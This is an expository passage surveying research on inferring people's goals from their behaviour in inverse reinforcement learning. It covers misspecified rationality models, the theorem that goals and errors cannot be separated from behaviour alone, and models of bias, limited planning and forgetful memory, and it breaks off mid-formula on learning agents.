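The theorem seems to conflict with the earlier finding, from Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, that overestimating β is particularly harmful. The learner in that paper had far less data. It inferred each reward function from five pieces of feedback, choosing among 1,000 fixed candidates that might not include a suitably rescaled reward.

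With so little data, the assumed β determines how strongly a mistake counts against the true reward. Ghosal and colleagues proved that when someone makes a poor choice, the probability of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. A learner that assumes too high a β will therefore reject the true reward too readily. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward stays among the best explanations whatever β the learner assumes. Ghosal and colleagues so advise erring towards a low β.

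They also point out that people may give some kinds of feedback more reliably than others. Steering a robot with an awkward controller is difficult, while saying which of two routes looks better may be easy. In one simulation they set β at 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons, while the default assumption was 1 for all feedback.

Even unlimited data might not correct such an error. In a hypothetical case, demonstrations reveal how much someone values speed, and comparisons reveal how much they value comfort. A learner that assumes β = 1 for both infers a value for speed that is ten times too small and a value for comfort that is ten times too large. Either error would be harmless alone, but together they distort the trade-off between speed and comfort by a factor of 100.

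A misjudged β also affects what feedback a learner asks for. Comparisons were more informative than demonstrations for people with a low β, because a person giving a demonstration is free to do anything and can make many mistakes that reveal little about their goal. For people with a high β, demonstrations were more informative. So a learner that overestimates people's skill may keep asking for demonstrations when it should ask for comparisons.

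Ghosal and colleagues estimated β by first asking people to pursue known goals. They tested this method on simulated people who had biases and also made random slips. When the learner inferred rewards from demonstrations, fitting β improved the results for people who were myopic or had an extremal bias, but not for optimistic people. The best β for an optimistic person varied more between goals, so a value measured on one goal was a poor guide to the next. Even where fitting helped, a learner with the correct model of the bias often did much better.

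A study with seven human users gave similar results. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult, and fitting β improved what the learner inferred from them. Fitting β made little difference for comparisons, which users answered almost perfectly. With so few users, the study shows that the method can work but not how much it would usually help.

### When tiny errors can have large effects

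The noisy-rational model is much less robust to errors about how people discount the future or how they think the world works. Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that such errors make it fail even the weaker test. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they showed that even a small error is not guaranteed to lead to a similar reward, contrary to what they had presumed earlier.

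Skalse and Abate measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means the two rank all plans in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. They proved that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can put the inferred reward about 0.5 away from the true one, which is no better than picking a reward at random.

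In an invented example, a person can pay 900 units today to receive 1,000 tomorrow. If their discount factor is 0.9, the deal is worth −900 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so they are indifferent to it. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 would calculate its value as 10. To explain the person's indifference, the learner infers that tomorrow's payment is worth only about 989 to them. When it later advises them using the correct discount factor, it treats the deal as a loss of about 10 units. This error is large enough to outweigh any preference worth one or two units, and it grows with the size of the deal.

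A similar theorem covers a learner that is wrong about how a person thinks the world works. A large gamble at exactly fair odds has an expected value of zero to someone who knows the odds, but a learner that thinks the person has slightly different odds in mind will misjudge how much they expect to win or lose.

A small change in the behaviour itself can be even worse, bringing the distance close to 1. With β = 1, someone who prefers tea to coffee by only 0.01 units chooses tea 50.25% of the time. If some habit lowers this to 49.75%, the learner infers an equally slight preference for coffee. This exactly reverses the ranking, although the person would hardly notice the difference.

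These theorems describe worst cases. A single pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantee, and the theorems do not show how often a learner would encounter such a pair. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, provided that the true one is not ruled out.

### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, were more optimistic, but also began with a worst case. In their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1 and generally prefers low numbers but greatly overvalues a tiny range next to 1. The range can be so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly differs from the learner's model. If the learner sees only one choice and it falls in that range, it will conclude that the person likes high numbers. Hong and colleagues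 proved that a similar case exists for any set of observed actions, if actions can vary continuously. They consider such cases unlikely in practice because the bias has to fall exactly on the actions the learner sees.

Their main theorem rules these cases out and gives a limit on the error:

average squared reward error ≤ (2 / c) × model error

The reward error is the difference between the true and inferred values of the numbers that define the reward. The model error measures how badly the human model predicts the person's actions, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The limit applies to the square of the reward error, so cutting the model error to a quarter halves the limit on the reward error itself.

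The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that as a reward increases, an option that has become less attractive can't become more attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple maze can violate this condition. In their maze, going up is the best move when the reward is low or high, but not in between.

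Even where the condition holds, the limit can be too loose to be useful. For a person who discounts the future differently from the model, Hong and colleagues proved that the model error is at most

2 × number of actions × largest reward × difference in γ / [(1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)]

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the two discount factors. One of their mazes has five actions and a largest reward of 3. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.98 and the person's is 0.97, the formula gives a limit of 500. But the learner is choosing among rewards between 1 and 4, so its squared error can never exceed 9. Unless c is above about 110, the theorem adds nothing to what we already know.

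The experiments are therefore better evidence than the formula. They used simulated people with false beliefs about how their actions worked, in three mazes and a spacecraft-landing game. The maze experiments also simulated myopia. Small errors in the model of the person consistently went with small errors in the inferred reward.

Hong and colleagues then collected landings from ten human players. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed good piloting could be wrong about where they were trying to land. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, and gave the learner a series of human models that mixed this program with a near-optimal pilot in different proportions. The learner located the landing pad more accurately as the imitation program's share increased.

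This is encouraging, but the mixtures moved steadily towards the right answer. Real improvements to a human model are less steady, because a researcher may correct one bias and leave another that used to offset it. The learner also had to infer only one number, the position of the pad.

### Why the two theories disagree

The two sets of theorems don't contradict each other, because they measure different things under different assumptions.

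| | Skalse and Abate (2024) | Hong and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of reward error | How differently two rewards rank plans | Squared distance between the numbers that define them |
| Possible rewards | Any reward function, unless restricted | Rewards of limited size, with a single one that fits best |
| Data | The person's exact behaviour | A sample, with the error averaged over possible samples |
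| Effect of a small model error | Can make the inferred reward unrelated or opposite to the true one | Limited, if strong log-concavity holds |

The two measures can give very different results for the tea drinker. If the learner infers a preference of 0.01 for coffee instead of tea, the error is tiny by Hong and colleagues' measure and the largest possible by Skalse and Abate's. If the learner correctly infers a preference for tea but makes it 100 times too strong, the error is larger than before by the first measure and zero by the second.

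Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues on these grounds. They also object that several reward functions usually fit the data equally well, and that it is unclear when strong log-concavity holds. They are right that when a machine will act on the reward, the ranking of plans matters more than the size of the numbers. But their measure ignores how important each preference is, so reversing a trivial one counts as much as reversing an important one.

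Which theory applies better depends on how much the learner knows in advance. If it only has to find a landing pad, few of the possible rewards are dangerous and a roughly accurate human model may be enough. If it has to learn what someone values in general, it can rule out far fewer rewards, and the warnings of Skalse and Abate are more relevant. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites both groups as evidence that inference can be very brittle when the human model is wrong. It proposes learning the link between behaviour and reward from tasks where the reward is already known.

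Most of these theories assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, although behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, found that the behaviour of people who discount hyperbolically generally does not contain enough information to identify the best plan for them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning what to do, such as someone new to a city who visits café B for weeks before discovering that they prefer café A. Earlier methods assumed that a person's way of behaving stays fixed.

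*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that when people are slightly mistaken about the aim of a task, a reward inferred from enough data works about as well in a new environment as their own behaviour would. This assumes that a single reward function, close to the true one, explains what the person does in every environment. The walker who thinks café A is closed does not meet this condition. They avoid the café on their own street but would visit another branch, so no fixed liking or dislike for the café explains both.

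## Can goals and errors be told apart from behaviour alone?

Goals and errors can't be told apart from behaviour without some assumption that comes from outside it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that many combinations of goals and errors explain the same behaviour perfectly, including some with opposite goals. A learner that doesn't know how people err therefore can't identify their goals just by looking for the combination that best explains what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann also argued that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem.

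### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward function R gives the value to the person of each action in each situation. The planner p is the person's decision procedure, including any biases. It turns a reward function into behaviour, π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. A planner–reward pair is compatible with the behaviour if

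p(R) = π

The learner in their theorem already knows π completely. It can predict everything the person will do, so it would learn nothing from watching longer. Its only task is to work out which planner and reward function produced the behaviour.

Suppose a café offers fruit, yoghurt and cake for dessert, and one customer always chooses cake. On reflection she values fruit at 2, yoghurt at 1 and cake at 0, but the sight of cake adds 3 to its appeal. The table shows this explanation and four others that fit her choices equally well.

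| Explanation | Value of fruit, yoghurt, cake | How the customer chooses | What a machine should serve her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 2, 1, 0 | Adds 3 to cake, then takes the highest | Fruit |
| Perfect planner | 0, 0, 1 | Takes the best | Cake |
| Perverse planner | 0, 0, −1 | Takes the worst | Fruit or yoghurt |
| Rule-follower | 0, 0, 0 | Takes cake, whatever its value | Anything |
| Intended, reversed | −2, −1, 0 | Flips every sign, adds 3 to cake, then takes the highest | Cake |

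Armstrong and Mindermann call the perfect planner, the perverse planner and the rule-follower degenerate because each can be paired with a reward function to explain any behaviour. For example, the perfect planner fits any behaviour if the learner assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The proof of the theorem also uses the rule-follower. This planner ignores rewards and always produces π, so it is compatible with every reward function, and the behaviour can't rule any of them out.

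Seeing the customer in new situations doesn't help. If the cake sells out and she takes fruit, the perfect-planner explanation still fits if it assigns a reward of 1 to fruit on days without cake. Filan (2020) raised a similar case in a podcast interview with the AI researcher Rohin Shah. A learner that sees someone eating cake will also see them putting on a seat belt, which suggests that they care about staying alive. Shah replied that a learner that assumes perfect choices could instead infer that they want to avoid violent accidents but don't mind dying from the effects of eating cake.

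Two compatible explanations of the same choices are already in everyday use. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare inverse reinforcement learning with a family of models from economics. In those models, people never slip. They always take the option with the highest r(a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a passing shift in taste that they know about and the observer does not. If the shifts follow what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, with scale σ, then for a single choice the observer sees

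P(a) ∝ exp(r(a) / σ)

This is the noisy-rational rule with β = 1/σ. Suppose a customer takes fruit on 73% of days and yoghurt on the rest. She may always prefer fruit but take yoghurt by mistake on 27% of days, or she may want yoghurt on those days. Her choices fit both explanations equally well, however long the record is. But a machine designed to correct her mistakes would always serve fruit, while one designed to follow her changing tastes would let her choose.

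### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of something.

A program that outputs any compatible pair needs only one more short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", to output the behaviour. So the behaviour can't be much more complex than the pair:

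K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant

In the other direction, a program that outputs the behaviour needs only a short addition to output a degenerate pair, such as "reward whatever π does, and take the action with the highest reward". So

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + a small constant

Together, the two imply that the degenerate pairs are at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. In a talk, Armstrong explained that the simplest explanations of what people do tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational", which implies that every decision anyone ever made was the best available.

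Simplicity is also a poor guide to whether someone wants a thing or wants to avoid it, because reversing both the planner and the reward function adds only two minus signs. The maze model of Baker and colleagues, for instance, describes a planner that minimises costs. A program that minimises costs is about as short as one that maximises rewards, so its length doesn't show whether its numbers represent costs or rewards.

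These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the intended pair has the shortest possible description and every rival has a very long one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which basic operations such as flipping a sign take little code. They also consider counting a program's running time along with its length, but this doesn't exclude the rule-follower, which runs about as fast as a program that simply produces the behaviour.

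Their further claim, that the intended pair is *more* complex than the degenerate ones, is a conjecture, which they support with three reasons. The intended pair has to specify how strong every bias is in every situation, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgements about what counts as rational, which differ between cultures, between people, and even within one person over time. Finally, nobody has yet found a simple way to infer the intended pair from behaviour.

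This part of the argument is weaker, because the intended pair may contain a great deal of information and still be part of the shortest program for the behaviour. If people choose by weighing rewards in a biased way, the shortest description of their behaviour might describe that process, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer. Small differences in length can matter, because the usual simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit of program. A pair that is ten bits longer starts out about a thousand times less likely. Simplicity could therefore favour the intended pair, but it is not guaranteed to.

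To tell goals from errors, the learner needs an assumption about how people err, such as "the sight of cake adds 3 to its appeal", or about what counts as an error, such as "giving in to the sight of cake is a mistake". Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They hope that a few minimal ones, combined with enough data, will be sufficient to learn what people want.

### Would it help to look inside?

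The theorem concerns behaviour alone, so one reply is to study how people reach their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which this works. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She stays in. Two explanations fit her choice, and they give her exactly opposite reward functions. She may want the money and have worked out that she will probably win, or she may be attracted to Bob, judge from his confidence that she will lose, and want to flatter him with a big win.

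If we could read Alice's decision procedure, we might see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether her rule was to stay in when she was likely to win or when she was likely to lose. The theorem as stated doesn't rule this out, because it covers only inference from behaviour. But we would need a new assumption about what the parts of her brain represent, such as which one stands for "chance of winning".

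Sometimes we can read an agent's whole program and still not know its goal. *Humans have no values*, a blog post with an early version of the argument, describes an agent that keeps pressing one of two buttons and changes buttons whenever an outsider flips a switch. Three descriptions fit this program. The agent may want to press the first button, with the switch acting like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the second, with the switch freeing it from tiresome social obligations. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys pressing.

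The post concludes that neither humans nor any other agents have values "unless you make strong assumptions about their rationality." This goes further than the theorem, which shows that behaviour does not determine a person's reward function. There may still be a fact about what the person wants. Someone who thinks wanting is a definite psychological state can accept the whole proof and conclude only that observers need more than behaviour to detect it.

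### Learning people's biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how much information a learner must be given. Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs behaviour. The learner can adjust the network until it imitates how a person plans, or keep the network fixed and adjust the rewards until they explain what the person does.

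The learner always assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. On its own, this still allows the reversed pair, so the researchers added one of two further assumptions:

- **Known rewards.** The learner saw 7,000 tasks in which it knew both the rewards and the behaviour. It learned the planner from these, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 other tasks.
- **Near-optimal start.** The learner knew none of the person's rewards. It first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner in simulated tasks and made a first guess at the person's rewards. It then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the behaviour in 8,000 tasks. Because it started from a perfect planner, it was likely to settle on one that was not too far from perfect.

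Each task was a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. The simulated people included a perfect planner, one who looked only a few steps ahead, one who was overconfident that each move would succeed and one who was underconfident. Two more discounted the future hyperbolically. The naive one gave in to small rewards along the way, while the sophisticated one foresaw the temptation and took a longer, riskier route to avoid it. Each of the six also had a noisy version that made random slips.

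The researchers scored each learner by computing the optimal plan for the rewards it inferred, then measuring the percentage of the maximum true reward that plan earned. The table gives the average scores.

| What the learner assumed | All 12 people | Six without slips | Six with slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known rewards on some tasks | 89.5 | 86.6 | 92.5 |
| Near-optimal start | 86.4 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
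| Noisy-rational planner | 79.7 | 74.6 | 84.8 |
| Perfect planner | 67.0 | 86.6 | 47.4 |
| Same planner in every task, nothing more | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The bottom row illustrates the theorem. Without a further assumption, the learner found rewards that were almost useless as a guide to what the person wanted, yet it predicted behaviour best. When the researchers moved the walls but kept the rewards the same, it correctly predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 62% for the learner with known rewards. Accurate predictions are therefore no evidence that a learner has found the right goal.

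The gains from learning biases were modest and uneven. The near-optimal start beat the two fixed assumptions on average, but mainly because it could adapt to whether a person made random slips. It did about as well as assuming a perfect planner for people without slips, and only one point better than assuming a noisy-rational planner for people with them. Using known rewards raised the score for the noisy hyperbolic discounters from about 76% under the noisy-rational assumption to almost 99%, but lowered it for the noisy overconfident person from 84% to 79%.

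The neural network also planned imperfectly. When the researchers replaced it with an exact calculation, the score for the perfect planner rose from 87% to 98%, and Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's errors outweighed the benefit of learning biases. The exact calculation scored at least 96% for four of the five biased people without slips, even though it ignored their biases. This was possible because, as Shah told Filan, success depended mainly on finding the square with the highest reward. When the otherwise perfect planner made random slips, however, the score fell to 9%.

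In the interview, Shah said he was surprised that known rewards had helped only slightly more than the near-optimal start. He had also come to see the noisy-rational rule as a fairly reasonable model, although he agreed that it would treat systematic errors as preferences. He did not expect the paper to matter for the alignment of advanced AI. He expected a helpful system to learn what people want mostly by other means, such as reading, asking people and checking its plans with them.

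Shah and colleagues restrict which planners a person might have. This makes the problem solvable, but each version of their method adds the assumption needed to tell goals from errors. The version with known rewards, like the later method in *Supervised Reward Inference*, also needs a way to find out those rewards. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets give twice the chance of winning and so should be worth exactly twice as much as one. But that holds only for people who treat probabilities rationally, and many do not.

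### How people manage it

One objection to the theorem is that people infer what others want every day, and the others often agree with the inference. In a blog post, *Is my result wrong*, Armstrong replies that both this observation and the theorem are correct. People have similar mental machinery for interpreting one another, so two observers of the same person tend to reach similar conclusions, which also tend to match the person's own view. The objection is therefore consistent with the theorem's premises, and the expectations people share are one source of the missing assumption.

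Observers can agree on an assumption and still be wrong. Many participants in the password experiments credited Taylor with the same impossible knowledge, and people generally seem to expect others to choose more rationally than they actually do.

Armstrong adds that these shared expectations vary somewhat between cultures and work well only in familiar situations. He gives the example of programmers who train a clickbait detector. They choose the examples and decide when the results look right, so the detector learns their judgement of what readers would really want to read. This is harmless while most people agree with the programmers, but the detector may do badly in situations that nobody had in mind.

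A machine might learn the same expectations from human writing. *From Weights to Words* (2026) finds that language models can give sensible verbal explanations of why someone made a choice. The researchers used such explanations to tell a preference-learning system which differences between options were likely to matter. In experiments on moral dilemmas (450 people) and films (449 people), this system did significantly better than a version based on random combinations of features. This is a promising way to supply the missing assumption, but a model that learns from human writing may also learn any mistakes people share about one another.

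### What people say, and how their values fit together

The customer might say that she wishes she had taken the fruit. Her remark is also behaviour, because π includes everything a person does. The perfect-planner explanation can account for it by adding that she wanted to say this. To treat her remark as evidence of a mistake, the learner has to assume that people's regrets are usually sincere and well informed.

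This assumption is much weaker than near-perfect planning, and it can be enough. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds that produce exactly the same records of a person but call for different actions. Any procedure that uses only the records behaves identically in both worlds, so its chances of acting correctly in each add up to at most 1. In at least one world, it is therefore wrong at least half the time. Longer records of the same kind don't help, but reliable statements of preference, experiments, or justified limits on which worlds are possible can help. People's statements may not be reliable, however. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions.

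de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes a different source of evidence. People value many things because of what those things lead to, so a learner can infer one value from another. If Miriam values being vaccinated only because it protects her from flu, then

value of vaccination = (value of no flu − value of flu) × (increase in her chance of avoiding flu)

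Suppose avoiding flu is worth 100 units to a woman, and she believes that vaccination raises her chance of avoiding it from 90% to 96%. Vaccination is then worth 6 units to her. A learner that observes her getting the injection can infer that she wants to avoid flu, and from that infer other things she probably wants.

De Font-Reaulx mainly wants to explain how a machine could predict values that people never get the chance to show. He is confident, for example, that Emmanuel Macron's cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, though he has never seen the cousin near one. His proposal also bears on the theorem, because he rejects the premise that a reward function can be any list of numbers. The perfect-planner explanation gives every action a separate reward, so it cannot include Miriam's reason for wanting the injection.

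The proposal does not exclude the reversed pair, because the equation still holds if we multiply every value in the formula by −1. A Miriam who wants flu and always acts against her wishes therefore fits the structure just as well. A learner has to rule her out by assuming, as de Font-Reaulx does, that people usually act in line with what they want. His method also relies on knowing what people believe, just as a learner needs to know that the walker thinks café A is closed.

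He leaves open what a machine should do when a value rests on a false belief. Suppose someone wants to smoke only because they think it barely affects their health. A machine could help them smoke, or it could act on what they would want if they knew the risks. Even a complete record of their behaviour and beliefs would not settle whether to treat their current desire or their informed one as their goal.

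## How can a model allow for people's mistakes?

A model can allow for mistakes by including the steps that produce them. The noisy-rational rule treats all error as random slips in the final choice. Other models place errors earlier, in what people believe, how far ahead they plan or what they remember, and are designed to infer the error as well as the goal. These models often match observers' judgements better, but each corrects only for the errors its designers included.

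Suppose a woman would be happiest eating at a vegetarian café but ends up in a doughnut shop. Her mistake could have arisen in several ways.

| Where the error lies | What happened | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | She wrongly thinks the café is closed | Telling her that it is open |
| Discounting | She passes the doughnut shop and gives in to temptation | Suggesting another route |
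| Planning | She doesn't foresee that the café will be full | Booking a table |
| Memory | She has forgotten where the café is | Reminding her |
| Goal | She mixes up the names of the two places | Asking which one she meant |
| Action | She walks through the wrong door | Pointing to the right one |
| Experience | She has never tried the café | Suggesting that she try it |

A noisy-rational learner can treat the visit only as a slip or as a sign that she likes doughnuts.

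### False beliefs and temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who may have false beliefs and may discount the future hyperbolically. One example is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value.

In one model, a reward d steps away counts for 1 / (1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how impatient the person is. With k = 1 and steps of one day, a person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, they switch to the $100. A naive planner doesn't foresee such reversals, while a sophisticated planner does.

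The main example is a walk through a neighbourhood with a vegetarian café and two identical doughnut shops. The following numbers are invented. A doughnut gives 10 units of reward immediately but takes away 8 one step later, when the person regrets eating it. The café gives 4 units immediately and 4 more one step later.

| Destination | Total reward | Value at the start | Value at the second shop's door |
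|---|---|---|---|
| First doughnut shop, 3 steps away | 2 | 0.90 | – |
| Second doughnut shop, 4 steps away | 2 | 0.67 | 6.00 |
| Café, 6 steps away, past the second shop | 8 | 1.07 | 2.33 |
| Café by a quieter route, 7 steps away | 8 | 0.94 | – |

Alice, a naive planner, sets off for the café by the shortest route. By the time she reaches the door of the second doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6 units to her and the café only 2.33, so she goes in. Beth, a sophisticated planner with the same tastes, knows that she would go in too. She expects the shortest route to lead to a doughnut worth 0.67 units, so she takes the quieter route.

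If Alice had simply wanted a doughnut, she would have gone to the first shop. If she is naive and makes no random slips, she must like the café enough to set out for it but not enough to resist the doughnut. With these numbers, each of the café's two rewards must be between about 3.4 and 10.3 units. Beth's route is harder to interpret if it also passes a closed noodle shop. She may have been avoiding temptation, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The model assigns a probability to each explanation.

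Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judges. In one experiment, 120 people who had seen two trips suggesting a liking for the café rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of a route like Alice's, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of a route like Beth's. In another, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts on two trips and the café on one. The model gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, and 54% of the judges agreed. A model that left out temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts.

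The judges' verdict has a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so it is hard to distinguish from an even split. It suggests that people don't just count choices, but it doesn't suggest that they favour the café. The judges could also be wrong about how temptation works, and Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority.

### Planning only part of the way

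People also fail because planning is hard. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Tan, Mann and colleagues (2020) argue that machines should understand how people fall short of their goals and "not take that as evidence that those goals were never desired". In one of their puzzles, a player wants a gem behind locked doors, and each key works only once. The player uses a key on the first door without collecting the other keys, and gets stuck.

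Their model describes a person who plans part of the way, acts, and plans again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. Each time, the person has a randomly drawn search budget, which limits how many situations they examine. They tend to examine promising ones first:

P(examining a situation) ∝ exp(−(cost so far + estimated remaining cost) / γ)

Here γ sets how random the search is. When the budget runs out, the person heads for the last situation they examined, even if it leads to a dead end.

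To infer the goal, the researchers developed an algorithm called sequential inverse plan search:

1. Create a set of hypotheses, each with one possible goal, and give them equal weight.
2. When the person moves, check whether each hypothesis already includes a plan for that moment. Extend only the plans that have run out.
3. Multiply the weight of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to what the person was seen to do.
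4. If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, copy those and drop the weak ones. Then try changing some of them, either by switching to a goal near the person's current position or by replanning from the point where the hypothesis stopped matching the path.
5. Add up the weights for each goal to get its posterior probability.

This takes far less calculation than the usual method, which first works out the best action in every situation for every goal. One of the test tasks, in which an attacker breaks into computer servers, has about 10³⁰ situations. The table gives each method's average computing time per step and the share of cases in which it ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the path.

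| Task | Plan search | Noisy-rational baseline | Baseline given the path in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 3 goals | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, keys and gems, 3 goals | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Spelling with blocks, 5 goals | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Server attacks, 20 goals | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

The baseline's scores of 33% and 5% are no better than guessing, because its calculations had not converged on an answer. The last column gives its scores when it is given in advance the situations that will matter, which is impossible in real use. With this information, it beat plan search on every task at this stage, although plan search was ahead on three of the four after a quarter of the path. So the clearest advantage of plan search is its speed. The test also favoured plan search, because the researchers generated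 the imperfect paths with the same model of planning that it assumed.

In one of two small pilot studies, eight people judged the goals behind ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with plan search's and 0.51 with those of the baseline that was given the path in advance. In the other pilot, five people completed the puzzles themselves, and plan search ranked their true goal first in 79% of the gem puzzles and 73% of the spelling tasks. The second result is especially useful because few studies in this field test a model of mistakes on behaviour that the researchers didn't design.

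### Confused goals and slips

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added two kinds of mistake to the same planner. At each step, the person has a small chance of confusing the goal with a similar one, or of correcting an earlier confusion. They also have a small chance of doing something other than what they planned.

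In the spelling task, for example, a player who wanted to spell "pear" stacked the blocks to read "paer". Observers recognised the intended word at once. The noisy-rational model gave a higher probability to "reap", because it takes fewer moves to spell from "paer". In a gem puzzle, a player wasted a key and could no longer reach the red gem. Observers correctly inferred that the player wanted the red gem, but the noisy-rational model shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the player could still reach without a key.

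The researchers analysed the judgements of 18 people who watched the gem puzzles and 27 who watched the spelling task. The full model's correlations with their average judgements were 0.87 for the gem puzzles and 0.86 for the spelling task, higher than those of the noisy-rational model or versions with one type of mistake removed. But in the gem puzzles, models that allowed only for slips did slightly better when the mistakes were slips. The noisy-rational model also did well when a player in the spelling task planned badly but had to undo only one or two moves, since this looks much like a slip. The full model is most useful when mistakes last for many moves or can't be undone.

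Observers could allow for mistakes without being able to describe them. When asked afterwards, they reported a mistake in 81% of the gem puzzles that contained one and 70% of the spelling tasks. However, they correctly identified slips only 20% of the time. As in the earlier maze studies, the researchers designed the paths themselves.

### Limited thinking time

In the noisy-rational model, a person's behaviour depends on how good the options are, not how hard they are to find. If the route to a person's favourite exit is equally long in two mazes, but one maze has many more dead ends, the model predicts the same behaviour in both. But a person who can think only a few moves ahead may reach the favourite exit in the simpler maze and settle for another in the harder one.

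Jacob and colleagues used the same method to estimate how many rounds of reasoning speakers did in the colour game and how far people search before acting. The method relies on searches that get deeper one step at a time. A search 20 moves deep also produces the results of every shallower search, so comparing all 20 possible limits takes little more work than running the deepest search once.

In a maze test, five simulated players looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. The method recovered these limits almost perfectly and predicted the players' next moves with 44% accuracy, compared with 20% for a noisy-rational model. The noisy-rational model's estimates of β barely differed between players, so they did not reflect the differences in how far the players planned. However, these were ideal conditions, because the simulated players searched exactly as the method assumed.

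The researchers then applied the method to human chess games, where the goal is known. It predicted about 44.2% of moves, only slightly more than the 43.6% to 43.8% predicted by a rival method that adjusted a different setting of the same search. More interestingly, the researchers' method inferred deeper searches for stronger players, for people facing stronger opponents and for games with more time per move. Its estimates came from the moves themselves, so this pattern is good evidence that the estimates reflect how much people think.

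### Imperfect memory

Someone looking for a lost phone may check odd places because they have forgotten where they last used it. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models such a person as acting sensibly on a faulty memory. Its simulated people see an object in a room, walk to a junction and have to turn towards a matching object. At each step, every stored memory of the object has a probability θ of disappearing. With θ = 0.4, the probability that a single memory survives five steps is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08.

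The simulated people plan around their forgetfulness. With θ = 0, they look once and go straight to the right place. With θ = 0.4, they look several times before leaving, and with θ = 0.7, they sometimes go back to check. With θ = 1, they don't look and turn at random. A learner that assumed perfect memory might infer from the return trips that the person likes the room.

To estimate θ, the learner considers a range of values and, for each one, tracks many guesses about what the person currently remembers. It gives more weight to values that make the person's actions more likely. On average, the error in the estimate fell by 90% within 45 steps and was below 0.01 after 100. Early estimates were less certain because different values can produce similar behaviour. In one run, the learner's early estimates did not clearly separate 0.4 from 0.6.

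Zhu and colleagues also trained an assistant that could remind the person of what they had seen or, for a larger penalty, tell them which way to go. It rarely interrupted people with good memories, gave more reminders to moderately forgetful people, and gave directions to those who would forget a reminder immediately. The assistant was given the right answer and the learner was given the goal, so these simulations test whether a learner can identify a person's limit, but not whether it can distinguish that limit from an unknown preference.

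### People who are still learning

People may also choose badly because they have not yet learned what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, from May 2026, proves what an observer can infer under two assumptions about how such people improve.

One assumption concerns regret, the reward a person has missed by not choosing the best option every time. For someone trying out cafés in a new city,

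regret after T visits = T × (reward of the best café) − total reward so far

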